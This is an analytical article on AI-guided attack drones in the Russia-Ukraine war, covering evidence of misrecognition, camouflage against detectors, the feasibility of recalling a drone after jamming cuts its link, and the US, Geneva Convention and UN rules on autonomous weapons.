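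Soon afterwards the journalist David Hambling noticed that the box and the words "target locked" had vanished from new Lancet videos. He concluded that Russia had released the software too early and withdrawn it. Three specialists told Breaking Defense that this was plausible, though one of them, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, doubted that independent confirmation was possible. Russia could instead have kept the software and removed the box from the videos it published.

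ZALA, which makes the Lancet, seems to have improved the software since. According to SOFX, the software can now distinguish a Gvozdika self-propelled gun from a Leopard 2 tank. Scout drones still find the target first and direct the Lancet to it, so the software doesn't have to search a large area.

### What the videos leave out

In May 2026 Lancet crews released a selection of attacks made with ZALA's newer guidance system, IRRA. www1.ru's *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment* (2026) lists 13 destroyed targets, including a tank, two radars and three pickup trucks. Every attack in the selection succeeded, so the system's success rate can't be calculated from it. Thirteen hits from 15 launches would be a rate of 87 per cent, while 13 from 130 would be 10 per cent.

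One of the 13 targets was a minivan. The Russian outlet calls it an enemy target but gives no evidence of who was using it. Soldiers and civilians both drive minivans, so a video of one exploding can't establish whether the software or the crew made a mistake.

Even a filmed hit may have done little damage. *Spiking The Guns* (2024), from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes an officer who had seen his gun "destroyed" several times online while it remained "alive and well". ISW found videos of Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers but none of them attacking camouflaged targets. The software may have been unable to find such targets, or perhaps nobody published the attempts.

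### Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia

Wreckage is better evidence than video because the side that launched the drone can't choose what the other side finds. Ukrainian investigators have examined several Molniyas, small Russian drones that look like model aircraft, after attacks on the southern city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine says Russia tested autonomous drones there in May 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Zakharchenko (2026) warned on 3 July, in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, that they might escape conventional drone detectors. Many such detectors work by picking up radio signals, and these drones apparently sent none.

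Three days later a Molniya exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian experts and officials told him that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall on the way in. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

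Several findings suggest that the drones were autonomous. They had cameras but no antennas, and the one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers on board. Ukrainian officials said the contents were unencrypted, so experts could view the stored terrain images and the code that determined which kinds of object the drone would attack.

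Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. However, Meduza notes that the article doesn't show wreckage from the drone that killed the three people, and the account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials alone. Reports of the death toll also differ; according to Mediafax's *Înaltul Comisar al ONU pentru Drepturile Omului s-a declarat îngrozit*, The Guardian reported only one death. Still, if a drone has no antenna and carries code for recognising targets, that is strong evidence that nobody approved its final choice of target.

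This incident is much weaker evidence of misrecognition. According to the Ukrainian account, people chose a civilian petrol station as the target, and the software then looked for the kind of object it had been trained to find. The drone failed to get around a building, as The Insider also reports, so the immediate error was in flying. A more accurate detector might have guided the drone to the propane tanks, where the explosion could have killed more people.

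Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been using pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations as test targets, along with military recruitment centres. They didn't know why. A large pale tank would suit a test because it is easy to recognise and burns visibly when hit, but the choice of a petrol station would still be deliberate.

Some experts cited by Kramer argue that weapons with onboard AI are safer than shells and unguided bombs because they can make decisions before they strike. But the software can spare a bystander only if it can recognise people and is programmed to break off the attack when it does. A detector that recognises only propane tanks would not detect a student running across the forecourt.

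The United Nations has not confirmed the Ukrainian findings. Volker Türk, its human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that he was "horrified" by reports of the deaths, according to The Straits Times' *UN rights chief ‘horrified’ by reports of fully autonomous killer drones*. He was responding to press coverage, so his speech isn't independent evidence. Two weeks earlier, senior UN and Red Cross officials had declined to comment on the case.

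### Geran drones in Kyiv

Russia uses similar software on the Geran, its version of the Iranian Shahed long-range attack drone. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* describes a downed drone that used an Nvidia computer to home in on a target without GPS.

In early December 2026 the military analyst Rob Lee wrote that Russia's 50th drone brigade was using AI-equipped Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia and Gerans against Kyiv. Some flew entirely by themselves, while others combined remote and automatic control. According to his post, as relayed in OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ* (2026), the software often marks things that aren't targets and should not be used without human involvement because of the danger to civilians. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), which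 cites the BBC, also reports that he described a significant number of errors. Neither account gives an error rate or an example of a building the software misidentified.

An attack on Kyiv on 2 December shows why such examples are hard to find. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* reports that Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones that day, nearly all at the capital. They killed ten people in the city and damaged the German embassy. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said jamming had blocked both satellite navigation and radio control. UNN's *Kyiv is being shelled "at random" using an autonomous guidance system* (2026) reports that the drones were therefore attacking "at random" on their autonomous guidance.

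tv3.lt's *Rusai griebėsi naujos taktikos* gives more of his explanation. A standard Shahed that can't find its target keeps searching until its fuel runs out, whereas one with a different program may attack almost anything. In neither case has the software necessarily mistaken one object for another. It may have found nothing that matched and followed an instruction that someone wrote for that situation.

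Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, called the attacks completely deliberate. That can be true even if Beskrestnov is right about the guidance, because a commander can deliberately attack a city with drones that are likely to miss their individual targets. Whoever launches them knows that homes and embassies are nearby. The embassy damage fits a random hit, but also Lee's view that Moscow had become less worried about harming diplomats.

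Air defence causes civilian deaths too. Officials in Kyiv attributed two deaths that day to falling debris and three to a strike on an infrastructure facility. To attribute a death to misrecognition, investigators would need to know what the drone was set to find, what its camera recorded and which object its software marked, none of which they can learn from a damaged building alone.

Beskrestnov also has a reason to stress the randomness, since he was explaining why drones still got through the jamming he was praising. Lee, however, describes the newer Geran-4 and Geran-5 as more accurate than earlier models and a greater threat to moving trains. Both accounts may be right if the drones are accurate with a working link and much less accurate without one. Jamming may then protect the intended target but increase the risk to places nearby.

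### Civilian lorries on a military road

Ukraine's drones could make similar mistakes. Its Hornets hunt for supply vehicles in occupied territory, on roads that civilians also use. Nick Brown of Janes said developers had trained the software on thousands of hours of wartime footage of Russian equipment, according to Teslova. In August 2026 Meduza reported no known deaths from Ukraine's Crimean tests of drones that select their own targets.

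Even a fairly accurate detector would be dangerous on such a road. Suppose it scans 500 civilian vehicles and 5 military ones, and marks 10 of the civilian vehicles (2 per cent) and 4 of the military ones as targets. A drone that attacks one of these 14 vehicles at random has a 71 per cent chance of choosing a civilian one. Even if the detector found all 5 military vehicles, two-thirds of the vehicles it marked would be civilian.

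Disguise makes this worse. Ukrainian drone commanders told Reuters that Russian forces have carried petrol in water tankers and diesel in repainted milk lorries, though Reuters couldn't verify their accounts (*Russia tries to jam Musk's Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones*, carried by Hindustan Times). The Insider's *Russian forces hide fuel in milk tankers and jam Starlink* adds that the Russians also store supplies in farm buildings and civilian petrol stations.

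The table shows how disguise and human checking would change the example. All its figures are invented.

| Situation | Military vehicles marked | Civilian vehicles marked | Share of marks that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Disguise halves the number of military vehicles found | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| Developers retrain the detector to find disguised vehicles, which doubles its false-alarm rate | 4 | 20 | 17% |
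| No disguise, and an operator rejects nine in ten false alarms and accepts nine in ten correct marks | 3.6 | 1 | 78% |

The third row is the most worrying for civilians. Once milk lorries carry military fuel, a developer has a reason to include milk lorries in the training pictures, and the camera can't show what a lorry is carrying. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, similarly told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that if you train an algorithm on military buses, you don't want it to extend what it has learned to school buses.

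Russian military bloggers discussed the same danger in May 2026. Jauns.lv's *"Iznīcinās visas fūres," krievu okupanti, apdraudot civiliedzīvotājus, slēpjas no ukraiņu droniem* reports that one channel suggested disguising fuel tankers as ordinary lorries, and a reader asked whether Ukrainian drones would then burn every lorry. The channel's administrator replied that a Hornet with a nearly empty battery and no priority target picks whatever would cause the most damage. He offered no evidence that the software works this way, and Brave1 insists that a person always authorises a strike. But human authorisation may not protect a lorry's driver if the operator, like the software, has only a picture of an ordinary lorry to go on.

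### Paint, covers and dummies

In June 2026 Russian military lorries appeared with bold black and white stripes, much like the "dazzle" camouflage of First World War ships. Dazzle made a ship's course and speed harder for a submarine's crew to judge, whereas the Russian stripes seem to be aimed at image recognition. Chapple reports in *Zebra Trucks* that experts think the stripes could hide a vehicle from a drone, though only briefly.

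De Cubber suggested that dark green paint and the letter Z, the mark of Russia's invasion, would both be strong clues for a detector. Stripes cover these clues with a pattern the detector was not trained on. In the Georgian edition of Chapple's report, Todd Humphreys, whose University of Texas team took over a drone with false GPS signals in 2012, agreed that the paint could hide a lorry from the software. A person would spot it at once. Developers would then need thousands of pictures of striped lorries to retrain the detector, after which the Russians could change the pattern.

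A lorry with wavy lines soon appeared, which suggests that the Russians were trying different patterns. The photographs don't show that a drone ever missed a striped lorry. Brave1 said only that Russia kept testing new camouflage and that Ukraine kept adapting. The outdoor experiments with printed patterns also give little reason to expect stripes to protect lorries reliably, though broad stripes should be visible from further away than fine printed details.

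Ukrainians have tried to confuse image recognition too. After the July attack, people in Zaporizhzhia put plastic sheets at various angles around the tanks at petrol stations, according to Yeniçağ's *Savaş alanında korkutan milat*. The sheets are meant to hide the shape that the Molniya's software looks for. They would be unlikely to fool a pilot who knew where the petrol station was. If the drone can't find a tank, it may fly on, dive anyway or look for another target nearby, depending on its program, so people at the pumps may still be hit even if the sheets hide the tanks.

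Russia began putting car tyres on the wings of parked bombers in 2023. The tyres may have been meant to absorb fragments from small drones, or to break up the aircraft's outline for weapons that compare the camera's view with a stored picture. Some Russian weapons reportedly make this comparison. After debris from a Lancet fell in central Kyiv in July 2026, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman said such a drone carries a photograph or short video of its target, according to TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv*. Tyres might spoil the comparison, but satellite pictures of tyres on a wing don't show that any weapon missed because of them. Like printed patterns, they would do little against target lock.

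Nets and cages work mainly as barriers. They can tangle a drone or set off its charge before it reaches the vehicle, whether a pilot or software is steering. A drone caught in a net is therefore good evidence that the barrier worked, but not that it interfered with the drone's software. Camouflage netting also hides a gun's outline, though a thermal camera may still detect a recently fired barrel.

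Smoke blocks the view for both a pilot and a tracker. Ordinary smoke is less effective against thermal cameras, so armies also use kinds that block infrared. As with dazzling, smoke must be released early to protect a parked vehicle. When a drone misses in smoke, the video rarely shows whether the smoke caused the miss or the vehicle had already moved.

Dummy weapons are mostly meant to fool people. Ukraine has built fake HIMARS rocket launchers and anti-aircraft radars that routinely trick Russian drone operators and artillery officers into wasting ammunition, according to Breaking Defense. A wooden or inflatable dummy can also fool a detector that has learned the shape of the real weapon, but it is less convincing to a thermal camera unless it has a heat source. Breaking Defense reports that machine vision is even easier to deceive than people are, but does not say how many decoys each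 has hit.

### What a person can add

A person who sees only the video may do little better than the software, because a good dummy launcher has the shape of a real one and two people in similar clothes can look alike. A developer at DevDroid, a Ukrainian maker of remote-controlled machine guns, fears that AI couldn't tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian in the same uniform, according to Digi24's *„Dronele care vânează soldați”*, based on a BBC report. The company's guns detect and follow people automatically but can't fire by themselves.

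A person can add information from outside the picture. A reconnaissance crew may have watched a milk lorry leave a fuel depot, or know that a rocket launcher hasn't moved for a week and is probably a plywood decoy. The Ukrainian crews who hit disguised tankers may have had that kind of help. Their successes don't show how often they were right, though. A fire confirms that a tanker disguised as a water carrier held petrol, but there is no such proof when the tanker really held water, and crews are less likely to describe that strike to a reporter.

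Jamming can prevent the operator from making that judgement. Beskrestnov estimated that by July 2026 Russia had deployed about ten systems that can each disrupt Starlink over roughly 20 square kilometres. If that area is a circle, its radius is about 2.5 kilometres. At that distance, a six-metre lorry is less than one pixel long in the example camera used earlier, so an operator whose link fails at the edge can't pick out a lorry near the centre. The crew must then give up the attack, rely on a position supplied in advance, or let the detector choose the target.

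## Rules and doctrine: whether an attack can be called off after the link is lost

An operator who loses the link to a drone over a busy road can no longer recall it. Recall means stopping or redirecting an attack after launch or after target lock. It requires a working link, a person who can see that something has changed, and enough time for the drone to turn away. The drone also needs a radio receiver, which some of the Russian V2Us described earlier seem not to have had.

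### How much time a recall takes

A drone flying at 30 metres per second that locks on to a target 500 metres away hits it about 17 seconds later. Even if the link holds, the operator can't use all of that time. Suppose the video arrives three seconds late, the operator takes three seconds to notice a civilian and decide, and the drone then has to move 20 metres sideways. Moving *d* metres sideways at an acceleration *a* takes √(2*d*/*a*) seconds, so at 5 metres per second squared the move takes 2.8 seconds. That makes 8.8 seconds in all, so the operator can call off the attack only if the civilian appears within about 7.8 seconds of the lock.

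At that moment the drone is still about 265 metres away. In the example camera used earlier, a person 1.7 metres tall is two pixels high at that distance and ten pixels high at 54 metres, less than two seconds before impact. With a camera like that, the operator usually can't see a reason to call off the attack until it is too late, so losing the link after the lock takes away less control than it seems to.

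Faster drones leave even less time for a recall. A Hornet's final approach lasts about nine seconds, almost exactly as long as the recall takes in this example. A reconnaissance drone overhead helps because its crew may notice the civilian sooner, but they then have to tell the operator. An order that only disarms the warhead saves the time the drone would need to turn away, though it still hits at full speed.

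A drone's 20-minute search without a link lasts about 70 times as long as the final approach above. In that time civilians may drive into the area, soldiers may surrender or a ceasefire may begin. If such events happen at random, at an average rate of *λ* an hour, the chance of at least one in *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*λt*). At three an hour, the chance is 1.4 per cent in 17 seconds, 22 per cent in five minutes and 63 per cent in 20 minutes. The real rate may be close to zero in an empty field at the front and much higher on a road through an occupied town.

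Soldiers in this war have surrendered to drones by raising their hands to the camera, and an operator watching the live video can turn the drone away. A detector trained to find soldiers will mark a soldier with raised hands like any other, unless its developers have trained it to recognize the gesture.

### What the drone does without orders

Before launch, someone has to decide what the drone will do if the link fails. Each option has a cost.

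| Behaviour | Lost attacks | Captured drones | Stray explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Fewest | Few, since the charge usually destroys the drone | Likely if the software has lost the target or picked the wrong one |
| Circle and wait | Some, depending on whether the link returns before the battery runs out | Possible once the battery is empty | Possible where the drone comes down |
| Return | Nearly all, though the crew may be able to use the drone again | Few, if it has the range to get home | Possible among the crew's own troops |
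| Land | All | Most | Possible later, when someone disturbs the charge |
| Destroy itself | All | Few | One, wherever the drone happens to be |

Returning also halves a drone's range. A drone with a 20-minute battery and a speed of 60 kilometres an hour can fly 20 kilometres one way, but only 10 kilometres out if it has to fly back. A returning drone may also lead the enemy to its crew.

The risk of landing a drone depends partly on what the enemy can learn from it after capture. CSIS reports that an adversary can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that strong encryption makes the software much harder to copy. Encryption therefore limits what the enemy can learn from a drone that lands intact, although the enemy still gets the airframe and the explosive.

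The harder choice is what the drone should do once the link is lost. A crew can set it to carry on unless someone orders it to stop, or to stop unless someone keeps approving the attack. Requiring continued approval lets the enemy stop every attack by jamming the link, which is the problem onboard vision is meant to solve. But if the drone carries on without approval, nobody can call off an attack that has become a mistake after the link is lost.

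The balance depends on *c*, the chance that something happens during the silence that ought to stop the attack. Stopping whenever the link fails gives up (1 − *c*)/*c* good attacks for every bad one it prevents. With the invented rate of three such events an hour, the figures are:

| Time without a link | Chance that the attack ought to stop | Good attacks given up for each bad one prevented |
|---|---|---|
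| 17 seconds | 1.4% | about 70 |
| 5 minutes | 22% | 3.5 |
| 20 minutes | 63% | 0.6 |

Few commanders would give up 70 sound attacks to prevent one bad one, particularly if the enemy could force the choice on them with a cheap jammer. After 20 minutes, the same rule prevents more bad attacks than good ones. This is a reason to let a locked drone finish its attack but to put a short time limit on a drone that is still searching. The calculation leaves out mistakes made before the link failed, such as a lock on the wrong lorry. Including them would raise *c* in every row.

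Designers could also keep a way to stop the drone after jamming has cut off all other communication, because a stop order is so short. Suppose the command link normally carries 12,800 bits a second and a coded stop order is 128 bits long. If the transmitter spreads those 128 bits over ten seconds, it sends a thousandth as many bits a second, and each bit gets a thousand times as much energy. In principle the order survives jamming a thousand times as strong, so a jammer of the same power would have to move in to about 1/32 of the distance to block it. Ten seconds is too slow for a drone that has locked on at 500 metres, but fast enough for one that is still partway through a 20-minute search.

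A stop order of this kind does not restore the drone's video, so it would help only if the operator learned of a reason to stop from another source, such as news of a ceasefire or a second drone that had spotted civilians. It also gives the enemy a radio input to attack. Authentication makes the order hard to forge, and an enemy who managed it could stop the drone but not steer it.

### Shells and missiles could never be recalled

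One objection is that armies have long used weapons that nobody can call back. A shell fired at a target 20 kilometres away is in the air for about a minute, and the gun crew cannot stop or redirect it. Most unguided rockets and many missiles cannot be called back after launch either. If the law allows a minute without control, it is hard to see why 17 seconds should be unacceptable.

The usual reply is that a shell goes to a point fixed in advance, while a searching drone selects its target after launch. Someone can watch that point from above until the gun fires and judge what lies around it, which is impossible for a lorry that won't enter the drone's search area for another quarter of an hour. The search area can also be much larger than the area a shell endangers. A shell that kills within 50 metres endangers about 0.008 square kilometres, and a grid square one kilometre on each side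 is about 127 times as large. But the drone strikes only one thing in that square, so if its software is good, most people there are safer than they would be under shellfire.

Like drones guided by machine vision, some older weapons select their targets after launch. In the Falklands War of 1982, Argentine pilots fired two Exocet missiles at a group of British ships. Decoy clouds of metal strips drew the missiles away from the warships, and the missiles hit the container ship Atlantic Conveyor instead, killing 12 men. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles for hours looking for a radar to attack, with no operator involved. However, few civilian objects give off a signal like an air-defence radar's, whereas an army lorry looks much like any other lorry.

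The objection mostly holds for target lock, because a person has chosen the object, the drone flies without control for less time than a shell, and its aim is often better. The one real difference is that the drone follows its target, which can put civilians at risk. A truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres in 17 seconds. If it turns into a market in that time, a shell lands on the empty road behind it, while the drone follows it in. Before locking on, the operator therefore has to consider everywhere the truck could reach before impact.

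The comparison with an artillery shell is a weaker defence of automatic target recognition than of locking onto a target that a person chose. A two-minute search over a trench line that civilians left years ago isn't very different from a barrage, and may be more discriminating. A 20-minute search along a supply road is much worse, because the software selects from vehicles that no person has seen. If a drone loses the truck that a person chose and locks onto another, the software has selected the new target. Nobody approved that attack, and without a link nobody will know about it until afterwards.

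### The American directive

The US military has the most detailed public rules on lost links. Under the 2012 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, if communications degraded or failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform was not to "autonomously select and engage" any target that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. A drone could therefore finish its attack on a truck its operator had selected, but it couldn't choose a different one.

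The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public edition, cancelled the older text and has no such sentence, so people who still quote that sentence as the American rule are out of date. Degraded communications now appear in the definition of "failure", alongside jamming, spoofing and decoys. Designers must reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures to acceptable levels while keeping the weapon effective. The definition adds that this doesn't mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

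Another clause, which comes closer to a rule on recall, requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A drone with no link can't get that input, so it must end the attack. But the clause protects people only outside the time and area limits set before launch. If a commander allows a 20-minute search and a ceasefire starts after ten minutes, the commander has no way to call the drone off.

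The definitions now cover much of what the old sentence covered. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Homing missiles that lock on after launch can also qualify as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that maximizes the chance that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on.

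| What the drone does after the link fails | 2012 sentence, for semi-autonomous weapons | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes an attack on the truck the operator chose | Allowed | Semi-autonomous, so no special senior review |
| Loses that truck and, by design, locks onto another | Not allowed | Autonomous, so senior review |
| Searches a grid square for any truck | Not allowed | Autonomous, so senior review |

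On this reading, an American copy of Ukraine's "middle strike" drones would be an autonomous weapon whenever it selected a launcher or radar to attack without an operator. It also would not count as "operator-supervised" once the link was lost, because that label requires an operator who can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

In a senior review, three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. They must check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and that people expect them to be useful where communications fail.

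The directive also repeats a principle the Pentagon adopted in 2020, that its AI systems must be "governable". This means it must be possible to disengage or switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. If a drone has no receiver, only its own software can do that, and that software may be causing the problem.

These rules may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Pentagon had not published a new version by late September, according to *미·러 주도로 빠진 'AI 무기 안전장치'…유엔 자율무기 규제 '후퇴' 논란* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, which cites The Washington Post. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous,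 operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Adding a clear sentence on lost links to the directive would be an easy way to distinguish the three.

American targeting doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. A version approved in April 2026 foresees systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The document also suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. But monitoring, like steering, requires a link, so no one can monitor such a drone once jamming succeeds.

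Other Western rules are more general. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American wording with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase settles whether a drone should carry on, circle or self-destruct when it loses the link to its operator.

### Precautions in attack

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, binds Russia and Ukraine, but the United States has not ratified it. Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires whoever plans an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. An attack must be cancelled or suspended if "it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

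Losing the link does not relieve a commander of responsibility. That last duty was written for people who can still stop an attack, and an army could argue that it no longer applies once nobody can see that the attack should stop. But the duty to choose suitable weapons applies before launch. A commander who expects to lose contact has to count the inability to recall the drone as one of the weapon's drawbacks, and ask whether a shorter search, a different road or a fibre-optic drone would do the job with less danger to civilians.

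The word "feasible" is open to interpretation. States generally take it to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A crew under heavy jamming may have no way to keep a link open, in which case the law doesn't require it to. But the crew's superiors still choose where the drone searches and for how long, and they can set a five-minute limit, for example, despite the jamming.

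Article 41 separately forbids attacks on anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender. A drone that has locked onto its target and is seconds from impact poses much the same problem under this rule as a shell already in flight. But a drone that hunts soldiers for 20 minutes without a link can repeatedly attack people who have clearly expressed that intention, unless its software recognises surrender.

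The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the laws of war, has wanted new binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It would ban those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, its 2021 position paper proposed limits on the kinds of target and on how long and where the weapons operate. It also called for supervision that lets people intervene and switch the weapon off in time. A drone that can't receive orders can't meet that last requirement, however good its software is. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the ICRC's underlying worry that a user who can't predict and limit a weapon's effects will struggle to follow the rules that protect civilians.

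The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines is a precedent for dealing with loss of control by treaty. It forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them, and it forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing. The negotiators accepted that nobody could call these weapons back, so they limited how long the danger could last. A time limit would also suit a searching drone, but it would have to be much shorter than an hour.

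### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Decisions need consensus, so any one state can block them. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, did most of the drafting. Its *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. A drone that has only target lock falls outside that definition, because a person selects the target.

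The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chairman's remarks to delegates. Segye Ilbo, citing a Washington Post report based on three unnamed sources, says American and Russian diplomats reworked the text for about 15 hours at the end of the talks. They reportedly removed wording that such weapons should work predictably and reliably, and a requirement that a person review AI-selected targets before an attack. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN didn't answer the newspaper's questions.

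Both deleted passages matter more when a drone cannot be recalled, although neither was a rule on recall. If nobody can stop a drone after launch, review before launch is the only human check on the individual target. When a drone has to act alone for 20 minutes, its commander can judge the risk only if its behaviour is predictable.

Campaigners hoped the treaty's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, would go further. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that more than 100 states wanted a new treaty, but that Russia dragged out the talks and the United States also opposed binding rules.

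The conference agreed to two more years of work after a last session that ran into the early hours of 21 November. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that, a month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

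Until at least 2028, the existing laws of war and each army's own rules will determine whether a drone may keep searching after its link fails. A court could apply the laws of war, but they set no time limit on the search and don't require the drone to have a receiver. A manufacturer can't infer either requirement from the word "feasible".

### Ukraine's case for fewer limits

Ukraine has better reasons than most countries to resist a strict rule. It is defending its own territory against a larger army, and officials and manufacturers told CSIS that replacing soldiers with machines was an existential necessity for its forces. If drones had to call off an attack whenever the link failed, Russia could stop Ukrainian attacks by jamming the link. Russia would gain a further advantage if it ignored the rule itself, as the V2U and the drones over Zaporizhzhia suggest it might.

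Keeping a link open also endangers the crew, because transmitting for the whole flight gives the enemy a signal to locate. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia has made killing drone operators a priority, particularly through its Rubicon drone centre, and that autonomy would let crews launch from further away. Keeping the link to protect a civilian near the target may therefore put the operator at some risk, and a fair judgement has to consider the danger to both.

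Ukraine's rules are unclear. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that the defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires humans to verify targets in the final stage. It later states that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons. CSIS likewise found no legal definition of them. An internal instruction could exist without a published policy, but outsiders can't check whether crews follow it.

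The engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy has described an attack that any such rule would have forbidden. He told New Scientist that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier, with targets programmed before launch and no connection to anyone. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Crews later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media treats his statements as the only evidence that such an attack has killed soldiers. If they are accurate, people learned what the drones had chosen only after the attack, when they could no longer stop it.

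Many Ukrainian developers don't want to go that far. Iryna Terekh of Fire Point told UNN that her company uses two arrangements. With a human "in the loop", a person takes part in the critical decision. With a human "on the loop", the system does some of the work alone while a person watches and can step in. A person can make the critical decision by choosing the target before jamming cuts the link, but nobody can watch and step in after that.

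Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that a human in the loop achieves much even when the link works. He told UNITED24 Media that operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. He also expects any country that faces an existential threat to use whatever it has. The pressure to defer weakens the case for recall, since a right to intervene is of little use if operators never exercise it. Recall still matters when the reason to stop comes from outside the machine, such as a ceasefire, because the operator then has no machine judgment to defer to.

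Ukraine's argument is very strong for target lock, because a person has picked the target, the drone flies without a link for only seconds, and a duty to break off the attack would mostly protect Russian vehicles. It is also fairly strong for short searches over ground that civilians have left. It is weakest on the supply roads of occupied territory, where many of the drivers are Ukraine's own citizens. Under the laws of war, Ukraine has the same duty to protect civilians as Russia does, even though Ukraine was attacked.

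The army also has reason to keep some means of recall to protect its own troops. Sources told Euromaidan Press that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, were wary of autonomous weapons if false alarms could lead to attacks on their own side. Both armies use Soviet-designed tanks, and a detector trained to recognize a T-72 by its shape can't distinguish a Ukrainian one from a Russian one. If friendly troops advance into a search area after the link has failed, their commander will want a way to call off the attack. Kyiv hasn't opposed all rules either. LB.ua lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one.

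### Orders to stand down and third states

Recall also matters to governments that are trying to end a war or avoid a wider one. If leaders agree to stop, an order to stand down may not reach drones already in flight. If Ukraine launches 110 Hornets a day and each flies for an hour, an average of four or five are in the air at any time, and most of them probably have working links. Long-range drones are a bigger problem because dozens may be launched together, and a 1,000-kilometre flight at 150 kilometres an hour takes almost seven hours.

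For a planned ceasefire, each side can simply stop launching early enough for its last drones to come down before the deadline. The danger arises when a government has to call off an attack suddenly, for example because it realises in the middle of a raid that it has misread the other side. A long-range drone with no receiver will keep flying for hours towards its target, such as a refinery, but its government knows the target and can warn the other side. If the drone searches for its own target, the government can only tell the other side which area is at risk.

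The other fear is that a drone will strike the forces of a country outside the war. A detector that classifies equipment by type does not identify its nationality, and several of Russia's and Ukraine's neighbours use the same Soviet-designed vehicles. A geographic boundary in the mission file should keep the drone away from them, but only if the drone's navigation is accurate. Armed drones have already strayed into NATO countries.

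Those incidents only partly support the escalation argument. Armed drones crossed the borders of an alliance that has promised to defend its members, but the governments concerned didn't treat them as Ukrainian attacks. The completed investigations describe drones that lost their way rather than missed an order to turn back. The incidents are evidence that autonomous drones can end up in the wrong country, and that governments can respond without escalating.

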